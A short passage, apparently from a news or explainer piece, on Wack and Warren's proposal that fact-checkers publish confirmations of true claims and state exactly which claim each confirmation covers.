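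Wack and Warren want fact-checkers to consider choosing claims this way and publishing the confirmations. They cite a review of 67 experimental articles, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. They also want trials to test whether showing confirmations makes people trust posts that are accurate but misleading in context. A confirmation should therefore state exactly which claim it covers, so that readers don't apply it to the rest of the post.
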